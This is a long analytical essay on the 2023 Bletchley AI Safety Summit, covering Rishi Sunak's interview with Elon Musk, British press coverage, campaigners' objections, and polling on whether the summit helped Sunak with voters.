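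Musk and Sunak talked about robots mostly in jest, but with a serious point about keeping control of them. Musk said a humanoid robot "can basically chase you anywhere" and wondered what would happen if a software update made it unfriendly. Data Center Dynamics reported that he proposed a "hardwired local cutoff" that nobody could change over the internet. Sunak said that everyone had seen films that end with someone switching the robots off, and that delegates at Bletchley had discussed off-switches too. He sounded less serious about the loss of human control at Lancaster House than in his Royal Society speech, where he had presented it as the gravest danger.

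Sunak also asked why X had replaced much of its human moderation with "community notes", corrections that users write and rate. Musk answered that any censor would be biased and that whoever appointed the censors would control information. He wanted "a consensus driven approach to truth", and Gray quotes him as saying that "truth pays". Sunak spoke approvingly of the wisdom of crowds.

It was reasonable for a prime minister to raise this subject, but Sunak left out most of the case against X. Musk had dismissed hundreds of content moderators. A European Commission study had found that X had the highest ratio of disinformation posts among the large social networks, and the Commission had warned Musk about false information on the war between Israel and Hamas. PoliticsHome had reported all of this before the interview.

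### The regular pay cheque

The remark that hurt Sunak most was about start-ups. Musk said Britain needed a change of mindset and should celebrate people who create companies. Sunak agreed, and asked how the country could copy places like Silicon Valley, where people are "unafraid to give up the security of a regular pay cheque" and are "comfortable with failure". He admitted this was a "tricky cultural thing to do overnight".

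As part of his pitch to investors, Sunak's remark was quite ordinary. Founders and investors often say this sort of thing to each other, since most new companies fail and venture capital depends on people who will start another one afterwards. Sunak had worked in finance and studied at Stanford University, next to Silicon Valley, and he was speaking to a room full of business leaders. He also praised Britain's low taxes for AI start-ups.

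Sunak's remarks sounded different outside the room. Prices had risen sharply for two years, and many households relied on a regular pay cheque to stay out of debt. Labour's Jonathan Ashworth said that during "the worst cost-of-living crisis in memory" Sunak was telling Musk he wished people would "give up their jobs and be ready to fail". Ashworth was exaggerating, since Sunak had not urged anyone to resign, but the paraphrase was close enough to be effective. The headline of Wingate's (2023) report, *Sunak branded 'out of touch' for saying people should give up pay*, repeated Labour's charge.

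The New European's *Sunak's toadying interview with Elon Musk* made a better argument than Ashworth. It pointed out that people can afford to risk a start-up when they have something to fall back on, and that Sunak's government had repeatedly cut the welfare system. It also mocked Sunak for criticising others for clinging to a salary when he was so unpopular and in no hurry to call an election.

### How commentators reacted

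Sam Coates of Sky News called the interview "weird" and one of the "maddest" events he had covered, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk And Rishi Sunak Talk Robot Kill-Switches At AI Safety Summit*. A Sky News analysis, available as Newsio's *Rishi Sunak wanted to impress Elon Musk as he giggled along*, called getting Musk to the summit "undoubtedly a coup" but questioned whether Sunak should have been the one to interview him. Sunak did not ask Musk about his ability to influence the war in Ukraine through Starlink, his satellite internet company, or about the decisions he had to make over Gaza that might conflict with British policy.

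The New Statesman's reporter found the evening uncomfortable to watch, and wrote that when Sunak took off his jacket, it was surprising that he did not offer to polish Musk's shoes with it. In *The Independent*, *Excited schoolboy Sunak gushes as mentor Musk warns of humanoid robot catastrophe* (O'Grady, 2023) compared Sunak to a head boy whose famous speaker had actually turned up. The New European was harsher because it thought the summit had gone well until then, with a better guest list than expected, a respectable agreement, and Sunak about to enjoy a rare success.

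Some of the criticism came from Sunak's own party. The London Economic quoted Ed Vaizey, a Conservative peer and former culture minister, calling Musk's inclusion a "pathetic gimmick" and saying that Sunak was "playing the Mini-Me to Elon Musk".

Gray, the calmest of them, found the conversation hard to enjoy but also hard to hate. He called it "essentially banal" because everyone had been having the same one about AI all year. He did not find it shameful. He saw a slightly awkward man who was touchingly excited, and heard a good deal of corporate language about innovation and growth. He objected on political grounds, writing that most people would rather be able to see their GP.

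That seems the fairest judgement of what the two men said. Most of the anger was about the arrangements and Sunak's manner, which is perhaps why people who read only the transcript may wonder what caused it.

### Was Sunak looking for a job?

Many people suspected that Sunak was preparing for life after Downing Street. There was a precedent in Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who had joined Facebook in 2018 and was by then a senior executive at its parent company, Meta.

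Even before the interview, critics accused Sunak of using it to seek his next job. A Labour shadow minister, whom PoliticsHome did not name, said that he was promoting himself "for his future job post election on the west coast" and called the event "sycophantic and desperate". People at a fringe event in London said much the same. Early on the evening of 2 November, Moore's *When Rishi met Elon* (2023) was already treating the interview as a botched job application. Afterwards Liam Thorp of the *Liverpool Echo* joked that Sunak was pitching to future employers, and Data Center Dynamics called it his first interview for a role like Nick Clegg's at Meta.

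None of them had evidence beyond Sunak's manner and his poor prospects at the election. The New European found the theory unconvincing. It argued that looking too keen in public puts employers off, that Musk was too erratic to return a favour, and that he was so divisive that his admirers would not appeal to other companies. It concluded that Sunak did the interview because he "desperately wanted to do it".

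The New Statesman agreed that Sunak sounded like a candidate, but thought he was trying to remain prime minister. It cited a King's College London paper which found that 40% of Conservative voters who had backed Brexit now called themselves "anti-woke". Musk was popular with these voters and owned a large platform, so Sunak might have hoped he would become a new Rupert Murdoch, the newspaper owner whose support British politicians have long sought. Slobodian's later essay for the magazine, *How Rishi Sunak became the first Silicon Valley prime minister*, mentioned both theories but looked for earlier origins of Sunak's "fanboy-ish enthusiasm".

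The simplest and probably correct explanation is that Sunak admired technology founders, and had done so long before he needed a new career. He took advisory posts at Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, which made his critics' suspicions more plausible, but Musk owns neither company, and the posts do not show that Sunak was seeking a job in 2023.

### What each man gained

Musk gained a good deal from the hour-long interview. A prime minister hosted him, called him a "brilliant innovator and technologist" and asked him friendly questions. X, which Musk had bought for $44 billion a year before, got exclusive footage. The shares it had just given its staff suggested it was now worth $19 billion. Musk also had an AI company, xAI, to promote. GZERO Media noted that it released its first model, Grok, to testers that weekend.

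Sunak gained attention and an endorsement of the summit from someone investors and technology enthusiasts took seriously. Musk's support on China was also useful. But it was less clear that his approval helped Sunak with the wider public. A Savanta poll for PoliticsHome that week found that 55% of people thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

Musk had also undercut his endorsement before he gave it. Hours earlier he had posted a cartoon on X, captioned "Sigh", in which Britain, the United States, Europe and China warned of the dangers of AI while secretly hoping to develop it first. Musk was accusing Sunak and the other leaders of only pretending to care about safety. Sunak did not mention the cartoon on stage.

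Gill still judged the summit a success, but he found the conversation "oddly deferential" and thought that, to people outside the technology world, it might seem to "devalue the office of PM". He asked whether No 10 had needed "to yield so much of the framing to Musk just to secure the interview". Neither side published the terms, so it is unclear which Musk demanded and which No 10 offered.

A friendly format was defensible, because Musk was unpredictable and a quarrel on stage would have spoiled the end of the summit. In an earlier interview he had accused a BBC reporter of lying. Sunak had also faced journalists that afternoon, when they pressed him at his press conference on the lack of binding rules. But the format could have been friendly without giving X exclusive rights to the footage. Lakhani was there and could have questioned both men, so that Sunak did not have to act as interviewer.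 No 10 could probably have asked for better terms, since Musk had come to Bletchley anyway and had his own reasons to appear with a prime minister.

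## How did the British press cover the summit?

British press coverage of the summit was mixed and rather brief. Before it opened, reporters focused on the leaders who were staying away and the groups that had not been invited. Afterwards, most commentators accepted that getting the United States and China to sign the same declaration was an achievement, but they disagreed about what the other agreements were worth. By Saturday 4 November the summit was off the front pages.

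Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of the summit coverage. The nearest precedent is the Reuters Institute's 2018 study *An Industry-Led Debate*, which analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six British news outlets. Industry prompted most of the articles and supplied more of the sources than any other group. Without a similar study for 2023, front pages and individual articles can show which arguments appeared and which publications gave the summit prominence, but not how much space it received overall, whether the typical report was friendly, or what readers remembered.

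### Empty chairs

The guest list became a story well before the summit. On 21 October, Bloomberg's *Sunak's AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported that Olaf Scholz and Justin Trudeau would join Joe Biden in staying away, and that Emmanuel Macron and Japan's Fumio Kishida had not decided. Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only other Group of Seven (G7) leader expected to attend. Wingate's *Downing Street denies AI summit being snubbed by world leaders* (2023) reported that on 30 October No 10 was still insisting that Sunak did not feel snubbed. The Independent observed that much of the attention had gone to who was coming, while the government wanted to talk about a first international statement on the risks of AI.

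Politico gave a less flattering explanation for the absences than full diaries. According to The Week, it reported that the summit had "strained relations with allies" in the United States and the EU, who saw it as a distraction from their own, more substantial plans for AI. Kamala Harris and Ursula von der Leyen did come, so the irritation had limits. Gill also noted that the organisers had arranged the summit quickly and that key delegates confirmed very late. The absences were still a fair subject for reporters, because Sunak was presenting the summit as evidence of Britain's standing and the rank of the guests was one way to measure it.

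The organisers preferred to judge the summit by other measures. A government insider gave the Financial Times "four key results" to look for: a joint statement on risks, a safety institute, an international research panel and a host for the next summit. Politico said the summit's success could depend on whether both Washington and Beijing signed the statement. Sunak got all four results, which helps to explain why some later verdicts were so favourable. But he had already announced the institute, and he could create it without anyone else's agreement.

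### Too much doom, or too many rules?

Many articles published before the summit accused the government of worrying about the wrong dangers. The Week quoted a BBC report that some experts thought the government had "got its priorities wrong", because the extreme scenarios were unlikely while AI's energy use and effect on jobs were already causing concern. The Guardian, a left-leaning newspaper, published an article headlined "How the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business" (listed in Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest*, 2023).

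The trade press carried a fuller version of the argument. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported on a panel at the Royal Society the day before Sunak spoke there. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that makes generative AI models, said that the focus on frontier models reduced the debate to "a small basket of speculative risks". He worried more that a few companies would control AI, as one search engine and a handful of social networks had dominated the internet. This was partly a commercial concern, since his company had much bigger rivals. Gina Neff of Cambridge University, who had no such interest, also warned of new monopolies. She said that the public cared about how AI would remake the economy, and that this was not up for discussion at Bletchley.

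Other critics thought the talk of catastrophe would lead to too much regulation. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, compared the clamour over AI to the "moral panic" about video games in the 1980s. The Daily Telegraph, a conservative newspaper, was unimpressed and found his view unsurprising given his job. But according to the BBC's *Newspaper headlines*, the Telegraph also asked in its 2 November editorial whether people were overreacting, and whether governments might regulate AI until it was useless. That fear had little basis in Britain, where Sunak had just said he was in no hurry to pass a law.

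The charge of doom-mongering fitted Sunak's most quotable lines better than his government's research. In a discussion paper published on 25 October, DSIT called a loss of public trust in AI "the overarching risk". The paper also covered job losses, disinformation, the power of a few large companies and the loss of human control. However, few people read government discussion papers, and Sunak himself had chosen to read out the comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

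### The open letter

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak, calling the summit a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories wrote that the summit had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that a handful of corporations were trying to shape the rules.

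Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) listed Amnesty International, Liberty and union federations representing tens of millions of workers worldwide among the signatories. Computer Weekly picked out less predictable names, such as Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the AI Council, which advised the government.

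The signatories objected to both the guest list and the agenda. According to a statement in the TUC's press release, public bodies were already using AI and automated decisions in ways that exposed people to "error and bias on a massive scale". In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, a campaigner said that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people to shape the future of AI. Andrew Pakes of Prospect, a union for professional and technical workers, had already told Computer Weekly that no review of AI law could work without consulting the people it would affect.

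The Financial Times was the first to report the campaigners' open letter. The conservative Daily Mail then reported their complaint that Big Tech would be grading its own homework, and the socialist Morning Star reported their warning that Big Tech dominated the summit. The campaigners' own list, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 39 online items, but several appear to be reprints of one Associated Press story, many come from abroad, and a Guardian article dates from 16 November, ten days after the period the list is supposed to cover. More significantly, the list includes an appearance by Connected by Data on the BBC's six and ten o'clock television news. The campaigners counted only about 4,600 visitors to the letter's website, so most people who heard of the letter must have done so through the media.

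Before the summit, the government held or supported 24 events with partners such as the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK. Connected by Data named no union among these partners. Alongside the summit, Connected by Data ran its own panel of 11 members of the public, who attended events at the "AI Fringe" in London and made seven recommendations.

In *What has Sunak's AI summit achieved?*, Hardman, assistant editor of the conservative magazine The Spectator, pointed out that leaving out the TUC had let unions say that Sunak wasn't interested in jobs or workers' rights. There was a reasonable case for a small meeting on the most advanced models, and unions have no special knowledge of biological weapons, but the case was weaker because Sunak also wanted to reassure people about their jobs. When a journalist asked about jobs at his closing press conference,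 he said that AI could help someone working through the backlog at benefits tribunals finish faster. That was a sensible answer, but inviting the TUC would have been a better one and had little downside.

### Four front pages

The summit opened in a crowded news week, with the Covid inquiry hearing evidence about Boris Johnson's government and Israel at war with Hamas in Gaza. The Press Association (PA), a British news agency, summarised the main newspapers' front pages each day, and The Independent published these summaries in *What the papers say*.

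| Date | Papers that led on the summit | Main subjects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November | None | Covid inquiry, Gaza |
| 2 November | Daily Mail | Britons leaving Gaza, Covid inquiry |
| 3 November | The Guardian, The Times, The Daily Telegraph | Covid inquiry, interest rates |
| 4 November | None | Israel and Gaza, the Armistice Day marches |

The summit was the lead story on four of the 44 front pages the PA described over the four days. The Sun, Daily Mirror, Daily Express and Daily Star never led on it.

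The delegates agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, but no newspaper led on it, or on China's signature, the next morning. According to the Independent's summary, only the Mail led on the summit, with Elon Musk's "chilling" warning about AI. Four others led on the British citizens whom Egypt had let out of Gaza. The left-leaning New Statesman thought No 10 would be pleased with the Declaration, "however light-touch the wording".

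The war also affected coverage of the summit. Beforehand, the centre-right Times reported that civil servants had wanted to keep Israel out of the talks. But the Covid inquiry, which competed with the summit for coverage, was probably more damaging for Sunak. He was asking voters to trust his government to prepare for a rare disaster in the same week that they heard how badly the last one had gone. On the summit's first day, half a dozen papers led on evidence about Johnson and his former adviser Dominic Cummings, and the BBC's *Newspaper headlines* for that morning did not mention AI. A day later, a Times editorial concluded from the inquiry that the British system promoted "slippery amateurs".

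### Did Musk push the testing agreement out of the news?

Two accounts of the coverage seem to conflict. The Guardian said that Musk's conversation with Sunak had dominated the news and displaced the agreement on testing AI models. Gill, writing for the Institute for Government, a non-partisan think tank, thought that driverless cars and possible cures for cancer had dominated prime-time news. The government had said its greatest worry was a loss of trust in AI, so he counted this optimistic coverage as a "clear win" for Sunak.

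The newspapers of 3 November support part of the Guardian's account. The Times and the Telegraph both put Musk's prediction that AI would end the need for jobs on their front pages, according to the BBC's *Newspaper headlines*. The Times mentioned the testing agreement in the same story but made it sound stronger than it was, reporting that governments and spy agencies would vet new models "before they are allowed to be used". The Guardian itself reported that Sunak was "forced to defend" the agreement because it was voluntary. The Independent listed three papers as leading on the summit that day. Musk took the headlines in two of them, and the agreement got less space than it might have had.

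Gill's claim is harder to check because he was writing about television. He cited no particular bulletins, and the broadcasters' running orders do not appear to be public. The timing gives him some support. The conversation took place on the summit's last evening, and X was not due to stream it until 9pm, so Wednesday's bulletins could not have covered it and Thursday's early ones would have had little time to. The early news might well have been about medicine and cars, and the later news about Musk. But Gill was also glad that "tales of large scale human obsolescence" had not dominated, and in the newspapers that phrase is a fair description of what The Times and the Telegraph chose for their front pages.

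Sunak had prepared a message meant to give voters "peace of mind", but three of the four front pages on the summit featured an alarming remark by Musk, and the fourth featured an awkward question about Sunak's policy. By the following morning, according to The Independent, the papers had moved on to the chief rabbi's views on the Armistice Day marches, the BBC's pension costs and the former minister Nadine Dorries's book about the fall of Boris Johnson.

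### Success or failure?

Supporters and critics of the summit agreed that the Musk interview had been a mistake, or at least an embarrassment, and that the summit's texts had little substance. Most commentators, including those at the New European, a fiercely anti-Brexit newspaper that disliked almost everything else about Sunak, gave him credit for bringing together the Americans and the Chinese. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Politico that getting both countries to sign a statement was "a major achievement in itself", given the politics on each side. The Week quoted him alongside the Guardian's view that France's offer to host a later summit guaranteed that Sunak's initiative would "live on".

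Commentators disagreed mainly about whether a modest first step counted as success. Reuters' *AI summit a start but global agreement a distant hope* (2023) contrasted Sunak's "landmark agreements" with how far off any global plan for overseeing AI remained. Hardman was more sceptical, arguing that the government could not enforce a voluntary agreement and so depended on the goodwill of companies it had quarrelled with for years. She expected it would take many more summits to find out whether the agreement meant anything. She also thought Sunak had been forced to accept that Britain would not lead the world on AI safety, because the Americans had set up their own institute and Harris had given her own speech.

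Sunak's most thorough defender was Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor and former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit's first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he called the summit "a very good idea" and, overall, "very well executed". He compared it with the early internet, whose designers did not expect people to abuse it and never held a similar meeting. Governments and companies have suffered cyberattacks and other harms as a result. Martin also rejected the claim that Washington had upstaged Sunak. He thought the press in a more optimistic country would have reported proudly that a small power's summit had pushed a superpower into acting. He offered no evidence that the summit had done so, though the American institute's announcement was timed around it.

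He thought the word "summit" had been a mistake because it made people expect leaders to argue through the night over a binding text, when Bletchley was really a conference. He made the same point to the technology magazine PC Pro, where O'Malley's *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?* quoted him as saying that "the alternative was nothing at all". This was a little too generous, since Washington and Brussels were already writing their own rules, although neither was doing so with China.

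Martin also shared some of the critics' concerns. Years earlier, governments had prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came and neglected the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day. He feared that talk of extinction could lead to similarly wasted effort on AI, and he thought Harris had balanced the dangers better than Sunak. He expected countries such as India, Nigeria and Brazil to demand a larger say. He also acknowledged the worry that the largest companies wanted regulation because it would keep out competitors. Hostile articles had made all these points before the summit, but Martin did not think they were reasons to have stayed away.

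Gill called the summit "a brief success". He placed its results at the upper end of what had seemed possible two weeks earlier, but thought other countries had "humoured" Britain's wish to lead as much as they had embraced it, and might not do so again. With South Korea and France due to host the next meetings, he thought the high point of British influence might already have passed. His verdict is closer to Hardman's than it looks, since she was asking whether Britain now led the world and he was asking whether Sunak had got what he came for.

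The Independent, a liberal newspaper, published both mockery and praise. Moore and another of its writers had made fun of Sunak's admiration for Musk. A third did the same in *Sunak risked looking like a doofus*, but argued that the summit was a success. People had predicted that nobody would come and that the guests would agree on nothing useful, but enough senior people came, and all the independent specialists the columnist could find thought the Declaration worthwhile, often to their own surprise. The columnist doubted that robots would kill everyone, but thought it sensible for governments to keep up with a technology that might go wrong.

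The same column complained that the press had given Sunak no credit. In normal times, it argued, journalists would have said he had had a good week and contrasted his competence with the chaos that the Covid inquiry was describing. But the columnist thought British politics had reached a phase in which "the government can do no right". Martin suspected something similar, and imagined the fanfare if Tony Blair had held a global technology event in 1998.

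They were probably right about the mood, but the complaint goes too far. Gill praised the results, and the Guardian expected the initiative to last. Hardman's objections appeared in a magazine that usually favours the Conservatives, and they concerned enforcement and American policy, which would have been as much of a problem for a popular prime minister. The front pages are better evidence that Sunak got little credit. His best result, getting both Washington and Beijing to sign, led none of them. He had also helped to create the story that did better, by interviewing Musk on the day he announced the testing agreement.

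## Did the summit help Sunak with voters?

There is little sign that the summit helped Sunak with voters. Most people thought it important for Britain to host the summit, but fewer than two in five trusted the government to deal with the risks of AI. When pollsters asked people to name the country's main problems, AI was not on the list. Sunak was about as unpopular three weeks after the summit as he had been just before it, and he became more unpopular during the 2024 election campaign.

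### What people thought of the summit

Savanta polled 2,060 people across the UK for PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit But Thinks Big Tech Has Too Much Influence* and found that 76% thought it important for the UK to host the summit, while 15% did not.

Respondents readily called things important, though. Savanta also asked whether it was important for each of seven large countries to attend, and 63% said yes even for Brazil, which came last. The answer about China was more useful to Sunak, because 73% thought its attendance important and 14% did not, so most of the public did not share the objections of Liz Truss and the other Conservative hawks.

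Although the summit had support, more people distrusted the government on AI than trusted it. Savanta found that 38% trusted the government to develop policies against the risks of AI, while 51% did not. On making sure that Britain benefited from the technology, 40% trusted the government and 48% did not. The balance of Sunak's message was about right, since 46% wanted the government to pay equal attention to risks and opportunities.

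In the same week, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that just 14% of Britons, and only 17% of Conservative voters, had confidence in current and future governments to regulate AI effectively. The 14% figure is much lower than Savanta's 38%, perhaps because people can trust a government to write policies and still doubt that the policies will work.

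YouGov also asked what came to mind first when people heard about AI. Half thought of its effect on everyday life, such as jobs and society, and 18% thought of risks to humanity's survival. These figures were almost the same as in May, although experts had since compared AI with nuclear war, and Sunak had announced the summit and repeated the comparison in his Royal Society speech. Both companies asked their questions before the summit opened, so their polls could not measure its effect.

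### Popular testing, unpopular delay

The government's own Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a unit of DSIT, had paid the pollster Deltapoll to survey nine countries between 9 and 13 October. According to the centre's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023), 76% of the 1,090 British respondents agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI. Only Singapore had as high a figure. In Britain, 62% said they would support a government-backed AI safety institute.

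Ministers published these results on 27 October, the day after Sunak announced such an institute. They had asked the public about an institute two weeks before he promised it, so he could expect it to be popular. The idea probably didn't come from polling, because the taskforce was already testing models.

Other polls were less favourable to Sunak. Hayward (2023), in *Voters don't share Rishi Sunak's easy-going approach to AI*, reported a Survation poll for Luminate, a foundation that funds work on technology and democracy. In the poll, 71% thought technology companies should "prioritise quality and safety, even if it takes longer", and 12% preferred rapid innovation with some risk. Sunak also wanted safe AI, but he had refused to make companies slow down, and Labour was proposing rules that might do so.

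The campaign group ControlAI, which wants strict limits on advanced AI, asked the public more specific questions through YouGov on 18 and 19 October. Its *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 74% agreed that companies should have to register large training runs, 8% disagreed and 18% did not know. About 70% thought the government should be able to prohibit the release of a model. Labour promised a version of the registration requirement two weeks later, and Sunak's institute had no power to prohibit releases.

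These figures need some caution because a campaign group chooses its own questions. ControlAI noted that the public had supported every regulation it proposed, so people were probably agreeing with the general idea of regulation more than judging each measure. Only 6% told YouGov they understood the issues around AI "a great deal". But Survation, Deltapoll and YouGov all found large majorities in favour of caution on AI. Sunak's institute was popular and his delay on legislation was probably unpopular, although few voters are likely to have known about either.

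Polling also suggests that the summit dealt with the part of AI that worried people less. Middleton and Innes wrote *AI-pocalypse?* for Labour Together, a think tank close to Keir Starmer. They found that existential risk was only the fourth most common worry about AI, behind misinformation (82%), job losses (73%) and the use of AI to monitor or control people at work (72%). They had an interest in making Sunak look remote, but Savanta, which had no such interest, found something similar, with 73% concerned about crime and online safety and 70% about employment.

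People did worry about an AI catastrophe, but they had more immediate concerns. When Deltapoll read them the experts' statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, no more than 13% disagreed in any of the nine countries.

### Why approval did not become credit

Someone who tells a pollster that it is important for Britain to host a summit is agreeing with the pollster's statement, and may not have heard of the summit before. For the summit to help Sunak, that person would have had to notice it on their own, connect it with him and not just with Britain, believe it made them safer, and care enough about that for it to affect their vote.

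Sunak probably lost people at each of these steps. The summit led few front pages and had dropped off them by the weekend. Savanta asked about "the UK" as host, not about the prime minister, and half of its respondents doubted that his government could manage the risks. Voters also had no easy way to check whether the summit had made them safer.

Even voters who cared about AI had no particular reason to prefer the Conservatives, because Labour also supported the summit and the institute. Savanta found that 2019 Conservative and Labour voters had similar views on whether AI would be good or bad for Britain. In the ControlAI poll, 63% of Conservative voters and 73% of Labour voters thought AI was an important issue for public policy. When both parties' supporters want much the same thing, the issue mainly helps the party they trust to deliver it, and by late 2023 few people trusted Sunak's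 government to deliver much.

Some of this had nothing to do with AI. In his Blavatnik School of Government article, Ciaran Martin blamed "brand damage" to the British state, which he thought had made people cynical about whatever ministers announced. This fits the trust figures, but it also means that Sunak was trying to repair a reputation his own party had done much to damage. Gill thought Sunak was at ease with technology and business, but that it was hard to interest the public in them "without seeming out of touch". Sunak's remark to Musk about giving up a regular pay cheque showed how easily he could come across that way.

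### How much did AI matter to voters?

Pollsters measure an issue's salience, or how much it matters to voters, by asking people to name the country's main problems. For its monthly Issues Index, Ipsos asks people for the most important issue facing Britain and then for other important issues, without offering a list of answers.

Ipsos ran telephone surveys shortly before and after the summit. It interviewed 1,017 adults between 4 and 11 October for its *Issues Index October 2023* (2023). For its *Issues Index November 2023* (2023), it interviewed 1,008 between 8 and 14 November, starting six days after the summit closed.

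Some changes between the two surveys are due to chance, because Ipsos interviews different people each month. The standard error measures the typical size of these chance changes. If a share p of people give a particular answer and each survey has n people, the standard error is √(2p(1−p)/n). For an answer that 35% of people give, in surveys of 1,000, it is 2.1 percentage points.

Chance produces a change of more than about twice the standard error only one time in twenty, so a change of less than about 4 points in an answer this common may not reflect a real shift in opinion. The threshold is lower for rarer answers. The true margins are a little wider than the formula gives, because pollsters adjust their samples to match the population.

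| Issue | October 2023 | November 2023 | Change in points | Change needed to rule out chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 38% | 35% | −3 | 4.2 |
| Inflation and prices | 35% | 25% | −10 | 4.0 |
| NHS | 31% | 24% | −7 | 3.9 |
| Immigration | 22% | 22% | 0 | 3.6 |
| Housing | 16% | 18% | +2 | 3.3 |
| Defence and foreign affairs | 5% | 11% | +6 | 2.4 |
| AI or technology | Not listed | Not listed | | |
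| All other answers | 11% | 10% | −1 | 2.7 |

Three changes are too big to put down to chance. People worried less about inflation, which was falling, and mentioned the NHS less often, while concern about defence and foreign affairs more than doubled. In *The economy remains the most mentioned important issue facing Britain* (2023), Gideon Skinner, Ipsos' head of political research, put this rise down to "international events". The war in Gaza had started on 7 October, during the earlier survey. The index can therefore pick up a sudden change in what people care about within a month.

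The Ipsos survey does not show how many people mentioned AI. Both full lists have about 40 categories, including animal welfare, the countryside and the royal family, but none for AI or technology. Anyone who mentioned AI must have been counted under "other", along with every other subject that had no category. In November around four people in the whole survey mentioned the royal family, but Ipsos keeps categories for old subjects, so the lack of an AI category doesn't show that even fewer people mentioned AI. The share who did was certainly below 10% and probably far below it, and the "other" total did not rise after the summit.

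Polls that offer people a list of issues give higher figures than polls that don't. ONS (2023), an Office for National Statistics survey from 18 to 29 October, found that 59% thought climate change and the environment an important issue, compared with 14% in the October Ipsos Issues Index. Likewise, 66% of people told YouGov, in ControlAI's poll, that AI was an important issue for public policy, but hardly anyone brought it up unprompted with Ipsos. The unprompted figure is the better guide to whether an issue will win votes, because people aren't read a list of issues before they vote.

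The ONS asked again between 15 and 26 November. The cost of living was still first, at 89%, followed by the NHS and the economy.

AI has since become more visible, but it is still not much of a priority for voters. It had its own category in Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026), where 2% of people mentioned it. In Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026), 3% did, a difference well within chance. That put AI twentieth, just behind public services in general, and only five of the 995 people surveyed called it the most important issue. When YouGov (2026) gave 2,121 adults a list in January and let them pick up to three issues, only 5% picked technology and AI, while 54% picked the cost of living.

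Polls that ask people to name the country's biggest problems may seriously understate AI's political importance. *UK Compass*, a report on a December 2025 survey of 2,774 adults, argues that people meet AI through prices, job applications and hospital appointments, and so name those things instead. It found that 69% felt concerned about AI and 85% wanted stronger laws, but only 18% trusted the government to control it. People who had stopped supporting Labour since 2024 worried more about AI than those who had stayed.

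That last finding does not show that AI changed anyone's vote, because people who distrust the government may worry more about many things, including AI. But the report's main argument is plausible, and it suggests what Sunak might have done differently in 2023. Half the public already connected AI with jobs and everyday life. A summit about work would have addressed an existing worry among voters, though it would have had less to do with the dangers Sunak thought governments were neglecting.

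### What happened to Sunak's ratings

Pollsters also ask whether people view a politician favourably or unfavourably. The politician's net favourability is the favourable share minus the unfavourable share.

The best test of the summit's effect is a pair of online Ipsos polls that asked the same question just before the summit and three weeks after. From 27 to 30 October, Ipsos (2023) found that 22% of 1,055 adults had a favourable view of Sunak and 51% an unfavourable one, a net score of −29. *Majority of Britons hold unfavourable opinion of Rishi Sunak* (Ipsos, 2023) reported 24% and 52% among 1,066 adults from 24 to 27 November, a net score of −28.

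The standard error of the change in Sunak's favourable share is 1.8 points, so a rise of 2 points could easily be chance. Net scores vary more because they change when either the favourable or the unfavourable share changes. In polls of this size, the standard error of a change in the net score is about 3.5 points, and Sunak's net score had changed by one point.

This does not prove that the summit did nothing for him. The two polls are consistent with a small fall in his favourable share or a rise of about five points. They also cannot separate the summit from everything else that happened in those weeks:

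- On 7 November Parliament heard the King's Speech.
- On 13 November Sunak sacked his home secretary, Suella Braverman, and brought back the former prime minister David Cameron as foreign secretary.
- On 15 November the Supreme Court ruled that his plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda was unlawful. The same day, official figures showed that inflation had fallen to 4.6%, which met his pledge to halve it.
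- On 22 November Hunt cut national insurance, a tax on earnings.

Some of these events probably helped Sunak and others hurt him. They could have hidden a small gain from the summit, but a large and lasting one would probably have left some trace.

YouGov's figures look more encouraging at first. Sunak's net favourability was −41 at the end of August, according to YouGov's *The Tories trail Labour across key groups*, and −45 on 21 and 22 September, which *Only half as many Lib Dems have a positive view* reported as his worst score so far. By mid-December it was −49, which *At -49 the prime minister's net favourability rating* (2023) described as a fall of ten points since late November. His late-November score must therefore have been about −39, six points better than in September and two points better than in August.

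The summit probably doesn't explain this improvement, because Keir Starmer's rating followed the same course and he had not hosted a summit. His rating rose from −25 in September to about −13 in late November, twice Sunak's gain, then fell to −22 in December. Most likely, people felt a little kinder to both leaders for a few weeks, or the November sample happened to include more people who rated politicians generously. Either way, Sunak's gain disappeared within a fortnight. YouGov took the December poll just before a Commons vote on Sunak's new Rwanda bill, when his own MPs were openly fighting over it, and 56% of those who had voted Conservative in 2019 now had an unfavourable opinion of him.

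The two companies' scores are not comparable. Ipsos found far fewer people with an opinion either way, probably because it offered a neutral answer, so its net scores are less extreme.

Inflation was one of the problems people mentioned most, and Sunak could show that he had met his pledge on it, one of five he had made. Concern about inflation fell by ten points in a month, but his Ipsos rating hardly moved. Voters who did not reward him for lower inflation were unlikely to reward him for an institute that tested AI models. Keiran Pedley of Ipsos noted that Sunak had been more popular than his party in January, with a net score of −9 against −26 for the Conservatives. After a year of public worry about the cost of living, the NHS and immigration, he was almost as unpopular as the party.

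### AI in the 2024 campaign

Sunak still used some of the Bletchley message in election year. In a speech at the think tank Policy Exchange on 13 May 2024, he said that Britain was entering some of its most dangerous years and listed AI among the forces that would transform it. He asked voters to trust him rather than Starmer to keep them secure. AI was now one part of a broader argument that also covered Russia, Iran and illegal migration.

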